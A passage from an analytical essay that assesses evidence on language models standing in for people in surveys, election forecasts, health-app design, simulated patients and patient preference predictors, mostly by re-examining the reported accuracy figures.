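|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 77% |
| Digital twins | 0.748 | 92% |
| The same people, asked again | 0.817 | 100% |

Random answers reach 77% of the ceiling on this measure, so a twin that reaches 85% or 92% is only 8 or 15 percentage points better than random. The twins in these 19 studies covered 63% of the distance between the random score and the ceiling.

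Even that 63% accuracy depends little on knowledge of the individual. Peng and colleagues also built simple personas from 14 demographic facts about each person, and these were about as accurate as the full twins (the difference was not significant, p = .37). On most questions people's answers cluster together, so a model that predicts roughly the middle of the cluster for everyone can be close to nearly all of them, even if it can't distinguish those above the middle from those below.

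On a scale for feeling a lack of control, the demographic personas and the full twins had nearly the same accuracy, at 0.892 and 0.907, but their correlations with the human answers were 0.105 and 0.555 respectively. The personal details made the model much better at predicting who felt more in control than whom, though this improvement barely changed the accuracy score.

Park and colleagues reported a higher correlation than Peng and colleagues, but they computed it across questions for each person, not across people for each question. Nearly everyone agrees more with "parents should care for their children" than with "stealing is fine". A twin that reproduces only this shared pattern will have a high correlation across questions with any person it stands for, even if its answers don't reflect any differences between people. A designer who wants to tailor a product to individuals needs the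 correlation across people.

The detailed twins did have an advantage there. Peng and colleagues estimate that to match the twins' correlations, a researcher would have to run the actual study on about 180 people and train a standard machine-learning method on their answers. So a firm that already has detailed records may be able to use twins to estimate roughly which customers would like something more than others would, without running a new study. A summary of each person a tenth as long as the full record worked about as well, which makes this even cheaper.

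The twins were less useful for estimating what the whole group thinks. Their average answers were 0.352 standard deviations from the human averages, about as far off as the average of ten randomly chosen people would typically be, and twins built from full records did no better than those built from demographic facts. Their answers were also less varied than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They did better on social questions and personality, and worse on politics, the subject of most commercial interest in synthetic polling. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance.

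Gupta's 2026 *Science News* article, *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, also reports that twins don't yet reproduce the views of the individuals they are modelled on. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, point out that the detailed twins in published work are built from surveys and interviews conducted for that purpose, while companies mostly hold customer records, loyalty-card data and leftover data from old surveys. A firm can't assume that a twin built from loyalty-card data will perform as well as one built from 500 answers.

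### Votes and purchases

All these tests compare a model's answers with people's answers. Elections allow a comparison with how people vote, and a model can't have memorised the result of an election that hasn't happened yet. Verasight used the American midterm elections of November 2026 for such a test in *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026).

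For each of 14 contested Senate seats, Verasight drew 1,000 personas from a detailed table of the state's population. It had adjusted the table to the 2024 election result and recent national figures on party allegiance. It then asked GPT-6-sol, a new OpenAI model, for the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate. Verasight froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with averages of real polls at that time.

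| | Synthetic forecasts | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the parties (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The results come from preliminary returns, and Verasight again has a commercial interest in the outcome. The company made the synthetic forecasts itself, and a specialist might have made more accurate ones. But it documented its method publicly and finalised the forecasts in advance, so it had little opportunity to bias the result afterwards.

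How much worse were the synthetic forecasts? Squaring the typical error and subtracting the square of the average lean leaves the part that varied from state to state:

√(8.3² − 5.7²) ≈ 6.0 points for the synthetic forecasts

√(6.4² − 3.8²) ≈ 5.1 points for the polls

Much of the gap therefore came from a larger lean shared across the races, and without it the two methods differ by about one point. The fourteen races were also held on the same day under the same national influences, so they amount to far fewer than fourteen independent tests. The evidence favours the polls, but not strongly enough to show that they would always be more accurate.

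The simulated voters got the direction of most demographic divides right (r = 0.79 against a large survey of voters) but understated their size. They were least accurate for young people, independents and those who had not voted in 2024. The votes of these groups can't be inferred from a party label, and GPT-3 had also been least accurate for independents in 2023. The forecasts also needed human data, since the table of personas relied on real election returns and Pew's surveys. A designer simulating behaviour in a field without such records would start from a much worse position.

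Marketing surveys also measure stated intentions to buy, which can be mistaken for actual purchases. In a 2025 study with data from Colgate-Palmolive, Maier, Aslak and colleagues simulated customers' responses to 57 surveys about personal care products, which 9,300 people had answered. When they asked a model directly for a number from 1 to 5, its answers clustered too closely. They instead had the model describe its intention to buy in words, then measured how similar that text was to a reference statement for each point on the scale. This produced a realistic spread of answers and reached 90% of the reliability that people achieve when asked again.

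This is a good result for a company that would otherwise run the same survey. But the study didn't compare the simulated answers with purchases, so it can't show that the method predicts sales. The company would need sales figures from earlier launches to learn how well stated intentions predict sales, whether they come from people or a model.

Field experiments, which record what people do in ordinary life, could provide such a test for treatments. Results so far are mixed. Anthis and colleagues noted low correlations for the method that had done well on survey experiments, while Vivalt's newer models had some success forecasting the results of economic studies when prompted for the effect directly.

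### The case for pilots and the case against replacement

Supporters of simulation mostly defend it as a way to prepare human studies. A researcher can test hundreds of draft questions on a model because fatigue doesn't affect its answers. The model can also rate two versions of a message without the first affecting its rating of the second, which is impossible with one human participant. Ashokkumar and colleagues surveyed 460 social scientists about likely uses of simulation, then used their archive of experiments to examine three of those uses: pilot testing, choosing among treatments, and identifying published effects that need replication. In each case, researchers can run a human study afterward and correct the model's results.

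The results on experiments support this case fairly well. Bickley points out that combining GPT-4's forecasts with people's was more accurate than using either alone. A team planning an experiment could therefore have its members write down their own forecasts before seeing the model's, and then average the two. If the members see the model's forecasts first, theirs will partly copy them and averaging will improve accuracy less.

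Running pilot studies with a language model carries a risk that a human follow-up doesn't remove, because a model that can pick the most persuasive vaccination message can also pick the most harmful one. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 identify social media content likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley warns that a model might refuse to write such content but still help someone choose the most effective item from an existing list.

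Some supporters expect language models to be useful for more than pilot studies. Anthis, quoted in Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico*, thought another year of work could improve results substantially if other researchers joined in. Polling results have not yet supported this. Pew's digital twins did poorly in September 2026, and in November GPT-6-sol, a recent model, was still less accurate than ordinary polling averages.

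Zhicheng Lin rejects replacement on grounds that better scores would only partly answer. In a 2025 article, *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants*, Lin lists six mistakes:

- equating the prediction of the next word with human intelligence
- treating a model as the average human
- taking a match between model and people as an explanation of why people behave as they do
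- attributing human qualities to the model
- treating an identity, such as being a Black woman, as if it fixed a person's views
- using a model's output in place of human evidence

The tests bear directly on some of these warnings. A model that represents independents, Black adults and people with less education less well than others is a poor stand-in for the average person. The model's exaggeration of group differences in Pew's polls is what one would expect if it treats identities as fixed. Engineers might reduce both errors. Greater accuracy would not resolve the warning about explanation, because even a model that predicted every experiment perfectly would not explain why people respond as they do.

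A pollster or health agency may reasonably want a forecast without an explanation, but it still needs a way to check the forecast. Meteorologists check theirs against the weather every day and soon notice when a method stops working. Someone who replaces respondents altogether can't make that kind of check, and so may not notice if opinions change after the model's training ends. Lin accepts language models as tools for role-play and for trying out hypotheses quickly, provided that researchers validate the output against human data, and those who defend using the models in pilot studies agree.

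## Results for patients and health behaviour

Most polling studies can only compare simulated answers with other answers. In health care, researchers have also checked whether an app designed around invented users would suit real ones, and whether a chatbot that helps simulated patients also helps real patients. The two most detailed checks used language models from 2024, while later studies of how patients read and talk include models from 2025 and 2026.

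### An app that starts with invented users

Albers and colleagues studied four applications, including the smoking app that chooses among five persuasive options. All four had already run with real users, so the researchers could compare invented records with real ones.

| Application | What the app decides | Real records | What a good policy achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion to prepare for quitting smoking | Which of 5 persuasive options to use | 2,366 | More effort on the activities |
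| Activities for quitting smoking | Which of 53 activities to propose (14 actions after grouping) | 1,710 | More of six competencies built |
| Human feedback while preparing to quit | Whether to add a message from a human coach | 2,326 | More effort on the activities |
| Coping challenges for mental well-being | Which of 4 kinds of challenge to set | 5,199 | A varied set of challenges completed |

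Five open-weight models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, each generated 500 records per action. A learning algorithm then computed a policy from these records, as described earlier. The researchers used the policy to choose actions for simulated users whose effort and next states follow the real records.

If a certain kind of user rarely responded to a message in the original study, simulated users of that kind rarely respond either, whatever the language model predicted, because this test involves no language model. Albers and colleagues compared each result with the best policy they could compute from the real records.

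Only Llama 3.3 70B reached that best policy, and only when deciding whether to add human feedback. This was also the application with the simplest choice. If feedback helps most users, an app that always adds it would do well too, but the study doesn't report how that rule would score.

Every model's policy beat the weakest comparison, but this is less impressive than it sounds. The weakest comparison was a random choice for the activities and coping challenges, and the worst possible policy for persuasion and feedback. A policy can beat the worst possible one and still do worse than chance, so this result doesn't show whether the smoking app's messages would do better than random ones.

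In the coping application, the app can also do quite well without predicting behaviour, by counting which kinds of challenge a user has completed and setting a different kind next. Only Llama 3.3 70B did better than a policy based on these counts. In the activities application, all the models beat the equivalent policy.

Albers and colleagues also examined the estimates behind the policies, since a designer might use them to decide which actions to build. The best models' estimates were usually closer to the real data than simple guesses, such as assuming that every user makes an average effort. In the persuasion application, however, only one model's estimates were closer. The estimates stopped improving at about 200 generated records per action, because further records reduce variance but not bias.

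Estimates from 40 to 200 real records per action were more accurate than estimates from any number of generated records. The smoking app has five options, so it would need 200 to 1,000 real records, which 40 to 200 users could supply if each provided five.

The true number is probably somewhat higher, because Albers and colleagues drew the small samples from the same records that they treated as the truth, which favours the real data. The persuasion study has about 473 records per option, so a sample of 200 already includes about two fifths of the records it is compared with. Records from new users would not have this advantage. The overlap is much smaller for feedback and coping, which have more than 1,100 records per action, so correcting for it is unlikely to raise the number from hundreds of records to thousands.

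### Are people better at guessing?

For comparison, students and other easily recruited people made the same predictions from much the same descriptions. Policies based on the best models' predictions did about as well as policies based on these raters' predictions. Albers and colleagues conclude that the remaining error comes from a gap between imagining behaviour and doing it, which would limit anyone, rather than from a weakness of language models. They therefore expect little improvement from newer reasoning models.

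Their results fit this explanation only partly. The raters predicted users' next states better than every model in the activities and coping applications, so the models must have had some weakness of their own there. In the feedback application, several models beat the raters on both effort and next states, so the raters' performance can't be the upper limit. Some of the raters' error in that application may also be due to chance, because they made about 123 predictions per action across 12 user states, or roughly ten per estimate.

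The raters were also guessing what a stranger would do from a few facts, not imagining their own behaviour, and some said afterwards that they needed to know more about the person. To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to ask smokers how much effort they expect to make and then compare their answers with the effort they made. Even then, the comparison would partly depend on what smokers report, because the real effort scores in the three smoking studies are their own ratings from 0 to 10.

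Adding two to ten real records to the prompt clearly improved Llama 3.3 70B's predictions of next states in two of the three applications tested and slightly improved them in the third. This is the clearest evidence for a simpler explanation, that some of the error must have come from missing information about these particular users, which a small pilot study can provide. In the feedback application, however, the added records made the predictions of effort worse.

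One printed example of the model's reasoning suggests that it may overestimate how quickly support works. The imagined smoker rates the importance of preparing to quit at 0. After one activity and one message from a coach, the model predicts that this rating will rise to 4, the smoker's confidence will rise from 3 to 5, and their opinion of the feedback will rise from 6 to 7. One example can't establish how the model behaves on average, but designers should check for this pattern, because they can't use a simulation to tell which support is worth offering if all of it works immediately.

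### Medical advice for simulated patients and for people

In the smoking studies, the language model's predictions shaped the app. A developer can instead use a simulated patient to test a finished medical chatbot, by having the patient consult it and checking whether the patient reaches the right answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, run alongside a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK.

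Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios, such as a persistent headache, and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Each participant received up to two scenarios and had to choose a level of care and name the relevant conditions. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each group supplied 600 responses.

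The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. They later replaced the participants with GPT-4o, told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, and had it consult each of the three models ten times about each scenario.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients advised by the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
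| People advised by the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right level of care about as often as people with a chatbot, and did better at naming conditions, with odds 1.76 times as high (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13).

A relevant condition came up in 66 to 73% of the conversations, compared with more than 90% when the model had the full scenario. Of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, 16 began with a message that left out necessary information, and only seven of those people added more symptoms later. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Of the conditions people then listed, 38.7% were right, so people chose among these suggestions barely better than at random.

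Simulated patients reproduced part of this loss. They scored well below the models alone at naming conditions, though still far above people. But averages overstate their resemblance to people, because in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right level of care or all chose a wrong one. Ten people who each had a 43% chance of being right, the overall rate in the study, would all succeed or all fail only about 0.4% of the time.

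Nor did the simulation identify the scenarios that people found difficult. Bean and colleagues fitted a line to the success rates for the ten scenarios:

people's success rate = a + b × simulated patients' success rate

If b were 1, a difference between two scenarios in the simulation would carry over fully to people. For the level of care, b was 0.33 ± 0.25 with GPT-4o, 0.31 ± 0.31 with Llama 3 and 0.20 ± 0.38 with Command R+. These slopes imply that people would be right only 20 to 33 percentage points more often in a scenario that every simulated patient got right than in one that every simulated patient got wrong. For naming conditions, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01 respectively, so the simulation did not indicate which scenarios people found difficult. Ten scenarios are too few to measure a slope precisely, but all six margins of error exclude 1.

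A developer who tested only on simulated patients would have missed the most important result, that the chatbot gave people no advantage over a search engine, because the simulation had no control group. The developer would also have worked on the wrong scenarios, and probably on the wrong problem, since the models already had the medical knowledge but needed to ask better questions and make the right suggestion stand out, as a doctor does when taking a history.

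Simulated patients who are too alike can also hide dangerous inconsistency in a chatbot's advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Ten simulated patients who describe the case in much the same way may all get the right advice.

The study's participants were not ill, and someone in pain might describe symptoms more or less carefully than they did. The researchers added the simulations after registering their plan, and they used only one model and one prompt for the simulated patient. A simulated patient that leaves out some symptoms might behave more like a real person, but a designer would need human conversations to know what it should leave out and how often. The human data date from August to October 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the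 comparison with newer models and real users. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether people using them will do any better.

### Precautions in a pandemic

The results look better in *From Risk Perception to Behavior* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-4o to predict which precautions people in Beijing took against COVID-19. The study reports an accuracy of 72.7% without any behavioural data in the prompt and 81.8% with some. Such a tool might help health officials at the start of an outbreak, when they have to set rules before anyone has studied how people respond.

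Chen and colleagues gave the model a description of each resident, the state of the epidemic, local control measures and how worried the resident was about infection. The model then estimated how likely the resident was to take each of 11 precautions, such as wearing a mask in the lift or disinfecting parcels. They averaged ten runs, converted the result to a five-point scale from "never" to "always", and compared the simulated answers with those from a December 2020 survey.

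But 72.7% is not the share of residents whom the model predicted correctly. It means that 8 of the 11 precautions passed a statistical test, and 81.8% means that 9 did. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between two sets of cumulative shares, such as the share of people who take a precaution "sometimes" or less often. A precaution passed unless the gap was so large that it would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times. For two groups of n people, the largest gap that passes is about

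1.95 × √(2/n)

The matched sample had 120 residents, which allows a gap of about 25 percentage points between the simulated and real shares. If 40% of real residents wore a mask "sometimes" or less often, the simulated share could be anywhere from 15% to 65% and still count as accurate. Smaller samples make the test easier to pass, and with 30 people in each group the allowed gap would be 50 points.

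Chen and colleagues don't compare the model with a trivial guess, and the paper gives too few figures to calculate how one would score. For their test on a second survey, from August 2021, the obvious baseline is to assume that people still behaved as they had in the first. The model had the first survey's answers in its prompt, and its predictions passed for seven precautions. The average for avoiding frozen food, which had the largest decline in the analysis, fell from 3.61 to 3.20 between the surveys. On a five-point scale, that drop of 0.41 is the sum of four gaps, each the difference between the surveys in the share of people answering above a given cut-off. If it were spread evenly, each gap would be about 10 percentage points, well within the 25 allowed. Copying the first survey's answers might therefore have passed for many precautions as well.

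The method failed on the second survey for some precautions, including wearing a mask in lifts and in green spaces. Chen and colleagues think this is because mask wearing depends heavily on local circumstances and rules. If so, the method is weakest where officials most need it, which is in predicting how behaviour will change when the rules change.

The method also needs more human data than "without reference data" suggests, because the prompts included residents' survey answers about risk. In a new outbreak, someone would have to collect those answers, and could ask about precautions in the same questionnaire. GPT-4o was also trained on text written during and after the pandemic, and no such text would exist for a new disease.

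Chen and colleagues then simulated 120 combinations of infectiousness, death rate and control measures. They concluded that strict control measures can make people feel safe and so take fewer precautions. The idea is plausible and worth testing, but no human data support the 120 results, so officials should not yet base policy on them.

### How patients read and talk

Hospitals could use simulated patients to find out whether a letter is clear before sending it. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models’ Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries*, using four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and 99 people recruited online. A discharge summary tells patients leaving hospital about their diagnosis, medicines and follow-up care. Each person read three of four summaries and answered ten questions about each. Eight were about facts, such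 as whether the reader knew the names of all the medicines, and two were about how clear or difficult the summary seemed.

All four models tended to overestimate how easily readers find information. On three of the summaries, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always answered that the reader could identify facts such as the diagnosis, while 54 to 87% of people said the summary didn't provide them. The models also chose "I don't know" less often than people did. The instruction to reply with a single letter may have contributed by leaving them no other way to express doubt, although people answering by multiple choice had the same options and used them.

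Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the opposite mistake about how readers feel. When told to answer as someone with little education, it rated the summaries less clear than real readers with little education did. For three of the four summaries, those readers' most common answer was "very clear". Hospitals have most reason to worry about patients who find a letter perfectly clear but miss what they need from it. The model tended instead to simulate readers who find everything but feel unsure.

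The choice of model made a large difference. On questions about whether readers could identify a fact, Claude Opus 4.6 matched people's most common answer 83% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 24%. No model's answers were as close to the human readers' answers as those of two random halves of the readers were to each other. The questions about clarity and difficulty provide only eight comparisons in all, so differences between models on them are uncertain. The readers were also healthy volunteers, who may read more calmly than patients who have just left intensive care.

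Simulated patients make different errors in conversation. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared patients with depression simulated by seven models with human patients in a collection of counselling conversations. The human patients wrote 18 words per message on average, and the simulated ones wrote 64 to 319. At every point in the first 16 turns, more than 40% of the human patients were still stuck on their problem and reflected little on it. Like the smoker in the example from Llama, the simulated patients responded to support almost at once. They began to move on by about the third turn and were becoming noticeably more positive by the fourth.

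Larger models were not reliably better, and the simulation closest to the human conversations used a model with only 8 billion parameters. Twenty mental health professionals judged pairs of simulated patients. Their majority choice agreed with the benchmark in 92% of comparisons, though the patients in each pair were at least four places apart in the benchmark's ranking. The professionals described the less realistic patients as too polished and too aware of their own feelings.

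*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten language models with human actors playing patients with breathing problems. The models answered the questions that clinicians had asked the actors in 21 recorded interviews. Most models conveyed much the same medical content as the actors. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the actors' 12.9 words per turn, while the wordiest model averaged 89.7. All the models used fewer fillers and hesitations than the actors and followed the clinician's wording more closely.

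The models' answers were also more emotional than the actors'. About 69% of the actors' answers were neutral in tone, compared with about 51% of the models', which showed more fear, disgust and sadness. The simulated patients with depression also sent too few neutral messages, although they soon became too cheerful. In both studies, the models gave too few of the flat, routine replies that make up much of a real consultation.

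Neither study used recordings of real patients. Paid volunteers acted or wrote the conversations about depression, because privacy rules make therapy recordings hard to obtain. The breathing study also kept the clinician's questions fixed, so the model's answers never affected later questions. In a live conversation, a patient who reveals too much information could change the whole interview.

### Teaching and safety testing

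How much these errors matter depends on whether the simulated patient is used to train a person or to approve a product. In teaching, students practise on simulated patients and then see real ones under supervision. *EmoPatient* (2026), which describes a simulator for conversations about palliative care, cites prospective and randomised studies that found measurable benefits for clinical decision-making. One randomised trial, which Albers and colleagues also cite, combined simulated patients with structured feedback, so it doesn't show how much the patients' realism contributed.

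These results can be sound even if the simulated patients are unrealistic. To learn which questions to ask about a cough, a student needs consistent facts, which most models provide. Learning to respond to a despairing patient also requires realistic emotion, which most simulators treat as secondary, according to *EmoPatient*. Trainee counsellors might even learn to expect too much if they practise on simulated patients who explain themselves well and feel better by the fourth turn. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues warn that resemblance to human actors is not evidence of teaching value. Course directors should therefore test how well students work with people after the training.

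When developers use simulated patients to test a product's safety, no supervisor catches the simulation's errors before they affect real patients. A simulated patient who cooperates too readily makes the product look better than it is. Hoang and colleagues point out that this can happen in tests of counselling chatbots, because a simulated patient who improves quickly raises the chatbot's score whatever the chatbot says. Zhou and colleagues found that general-purpose simulated users also gave overly generous ratings.

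Simulated patients are still useful for finding faults. If a simulated patient plausibly describes a heart attack and a chatbot advises waiting until morning, the chatbot has a dangerous fault, even if the patient is unrealistic in other ways. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* used 60 invented people and 30 descriptions of symptoms in Japanese, without any real patients. It found that the model kept underestimating the urgency of cases with warning signs, even with settings that made its answers more repeatable. A developer can act on that finding immediately. Finding no such errors would have been weak evidence that the model was safe, since real people might describe the same symptoms differently or leave some out.

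*SIM-UT* (2026) uses simulated patients in this limited way. They are based on real conversations with medical chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India, and local teams checked them. *SIM-UT* reports that testing with simulated patients reduces the failures that reach users but doesn't eliminate them, because real conversations are longer and more varied than simulated ones. It therefore still requires live monitoring after launch, and it advises developers to recheck every repair whenever the underlying model changes.

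*DischargeBench* (2026) tests chatbots that explain discharge instructions, using 320 simulated cases with five runs each. Its developers also check the simulations by counting conversations that end too early or reach the 100-turn limit, and by examining whether particular kinds of patient cause them. They calculate margins of error from the 320 cases, not the 1,600 runs, so repeating a case doesn't make the result look more certain than it is. These margins cover how much a score might change with other simulated cases, but not the difference between simulated and real patients, which was at least 26 percentage points for naming a relevant condition in the study by Bean and colleagues.

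## Predicting the wishes of patients who cannot speak

An unconscious patient can't correct a wrong guess about what they want. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes the case of S, a 26-year-old married woman whose heart stopped at home. The lack of oxygen severely injured her brain. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial nutrition and hydration. She left no advance directive, a document that records which treatments a person would want if they could no longer decide. Her husband strongly disagrees with her parents about what she would have wanted.

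When a patient cannot speak, doctors usually ask relatives to act as surrogates. Under the standard of substituted judgment, surrogates should choose what the patient would choose, even if they themselves would prefer something else. The missing record is one person's answer to one question, and in most cases nobody can ever collect it.

### How often relatives are right

Researchers test surrogates by asking healthy or at least competent people what they would want in an imagined emergency, then asking a relative to predict their answer. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of studies from 1966 to 2005 in which surrogates were wrong about 32% of the time, often because they assumed the patient shared their own wishes. Howard and colleagues report that surrogates correctly predict choices between accepting and refusing a treatment 54 to 68% of the time, compared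 with 50% for random guessing.

In a study of 422 surrogates described in *Some surrogate decision makers are unprepared or unaware of role*, 46% said the patient had never discussed end-of-life wishes with them. In some of the research that Meier and colleagues review, such conversations made surrogates less likely to say they didn't know what the patient would want, but didn't clearly make their predictions more accurate.

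Their own study used 667 people aged 50 or over in Switzerland whose partners had answered the same survey. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes about medical treatment rather well or very well. One question asked whether the partner would want to forgo all life-prolonging measures after an accident, stroke or heart attack if doctors thought the partner was unlikely to regain the capacity to decide. On this question, 81.3% predicted their partner's answer correctly, 8.4% were wrong, and the rest had no idea.

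The partners who gave an answer were right 91% of the time, but 94.6% of respondents said they would want to forgo treatment, so a stranger who always answered "forgo" would have been right about 95% of the time. The stranger would also have been wrong about every person who wanted to go on living in that condition. An accuracy score gives equal weight to errors that end a life against the person's wishes and errors that prolong it against their wishes.

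### From group averages to one person's records

The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed an algorithm called a patient preference predictor. Researchers would ask a large random sample of the public which treatments they would want in various situations, and record traits such as age, gender and insurance status. The algorithm would learn how the answers vary with these traits, then use a new patient's traits to estimate their wishes. For S, it would estimate what young women of similar background say about tube feeding.

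Some critics object that this would fail to respect S even if the answer were right, because it would come from other people's values. Earp and colleagues therefore proposed a personalised version, the P4. They would fine-tune a language model on text written by or about a single patient, such as emails, social media posts, health records and transcripts of conversations with doctors. Developers could add questionnaires or choice games that the patient completed while well, and give medical material more weight by repeating it more often in training. The result would be a digital twin, like those used in surveys, that doctors could question about treatment. It is also meant to estimate how certain the patient would have been, and how much say they would have wanted their family to have.

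Public support for the simpler version seems high. In a survey of 1,169 people, 78.9% said they would want a predictor to play a part if a car accident left them unable to decide (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025, *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*).

### A test on resuscitation

Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built what they describe as the first proof of concept for predicting patients' preferences with machine learning. They used conventional methods, not a language model. Using data from 1,811 participants in the Swiss survey that Meier and colleagues also used, they trained three models to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, a second used data likely to be in electronic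 health records, and a third added richer information about personal preferences. On people left out of the training data, the best accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models predicted more accurately than the participants' partners did.

In the Code & Cure podcast episode *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, the hosts, an AI researcher and an emergency physician, put the partners' accuracy at around 58% and the demographic model's at above 60%. Much of the gap of more than 12 points between the best model and the partners may come from how the comparison treats people who admit that they don't know. The survey let partners answer "I have no idea", while a model always gives an answer.

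Meier and colleagues found that 27.3% of partners were wrong about resuscitation. If 58% were right, about 15% had no idea. Meier and colleagues also report that 63.3% of people wanted resuscitation. If the partners with no idea had all answered "yes" and been right at that rate, their guesses would have added about 9 points to the partners' score.

| Method of predicting the wish for resuscitation | Correct |
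|---|---|
| Partners, with "no idea" counted as wrong | about 58% |
| Always answering "yes" | about 63% |
| Partners, answering "yes" when they have no idea | about 67% |
| Best machine-learning model | 70.6% |

The figures come from different but overlapping samples, so the middle rows are approximate. They suggest that the best model is only a few points better than a partner with a simple fallback rule, and that the demographic model may hardly improve on the rule alone. Partners who felt they knew their partner's wishes were somewhat more accurate than those who did not. The evidence is therefore stronger for using such a model when relatives have no idea what the patient would want, or when there are no relatives, than for using it to overrule a confident relative.

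According to the podcast, age, sex and other demographic facts predicted the answer more strongly than medical history or personal values. This weakens the case for calling even the third model personal. The test also provides little evidence about S, who is 26, because the survey covers older adults.

### Learning from a person's own answers

A language model could instead learn from the patient's earlier choices. Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, gave GPT-4 sample answers from an experiment in which people choose between treatments with different features, and had it predict further choices. GPT-4 predicted 70.5% of these correctly (95% interval 68.3 to 72.7%). In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, then levelled off.

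Earlier predictions of patients' choices were around 70% accurate, about as accurate as those of human surrogates, but this may not show knowledge of individuals. In *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues describe these results as predictions of average choices, from data in which people's preferences were much alike. They consider it an open question whether language models can predict the choices of people whose preferences differ.

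*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether language models could predict how individual people would allocate a donated kidney. Adding 20 of a person's decisions to the prompt brought little or no systematic improvement. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions predicted that person's other choices with 82.4% accuracy, or 76.1% in a version that allowed indecision. The decisions therefore contained enough information about the person, but the language models failed to use it. Choosing which stranger gets a kidney is very different from choosing whether to stay on a ventilator, but this result is another reason to try a simple statistical model first when structured answers exist.

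Supporters of the P4 often cite the twins that Park and colleagues built from interviews. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, replying to critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), write that accuracy of about 85% would be much better than most human surrogates achieve. But Park's 85% is relative to how often participants repeated their own answers when retested, so the twins got fewer than 85% of the answers right, and perhaps no more than the 68% that the better surrogates reach. The interviews also covered people's lives and social attitudes, so they provide little evidence of how well a twin would predict medical choices. Earp and colleagues had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of their own when they wrote.

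### What people who can answer don't reveal

All these tests used people who could state their wishes, so that the predictions could be checked against them. Earp and colleagues accept that no method can be fully validated on the patients it is meant for. Those patients can't state their views now and may have left no record of them. Some die without regaining capacity, and those who recover may answer differently than they would have before, because a serious illness can change what a person values.

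*Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* reports that a project using patient data from Harborview, a hospital, can check a prediction only if the patient survives and can later confirm it. The test will therefore leave out patients who died after doctors withheld treatment, including any who would have wanted to be treated. This means it will miss the worst error a predictor can make, which is predicting that a patient would refuse treatment they would have wanted. The project's developer hopes eventually to predict preferences correctly about two thirds of the time, which would only match the better results for relatives.

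Testing on competent people avoids that gap but has others. The Swiss survey asked respondents about resuscitation in their current state of health, which was good or very good for most of them. *Patient preference predictors revisited* criticises predictors for ignoring the setting, the timing and the patient's relationships, all of which may matter to someone with a severe brain injury. The answers used to score the models may also be poor guides to what people want. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues point out that many people know little about how often resuscitation succeeds, so a "yes" may rest on a false belief about survival, and a model that reproduces it is still scored as correct.

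Wishes also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' end-of-life preferences were stable, but about 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably. Suppose that 30% of people have switched their answer to a yes-or-no question since a model learned it, and that the model's errors are unrelated to these switches. A model that was right about 70.6% of the old answers would then be right about the new ones with a probability of

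0.706 × 0.7 + 0.294 × 0.3 ≈ 0.58

The second part of this sum comes from cases where the model is wrong about the old answer but happens to match the new one. Real losses will depend on how old the records are. Relatives face the same difficulty, although a husband may have noticed a change of mind that S never wrote down.

There is some doubt about what a predictor should predict. Earp and colleagues say they would rather follow a patient's deeper values than reproduce every choice the patient would make, such as refusing a drip because of a morbid fear of needles. That is a reasonable aim, but it makes the predictor harder to test. When the model's prediction differs from what a competent person says, its developers could count the difference as a mistake or as insight into the person's real values. They need to decide which before they see the results.

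### Marchegiani's dilemma

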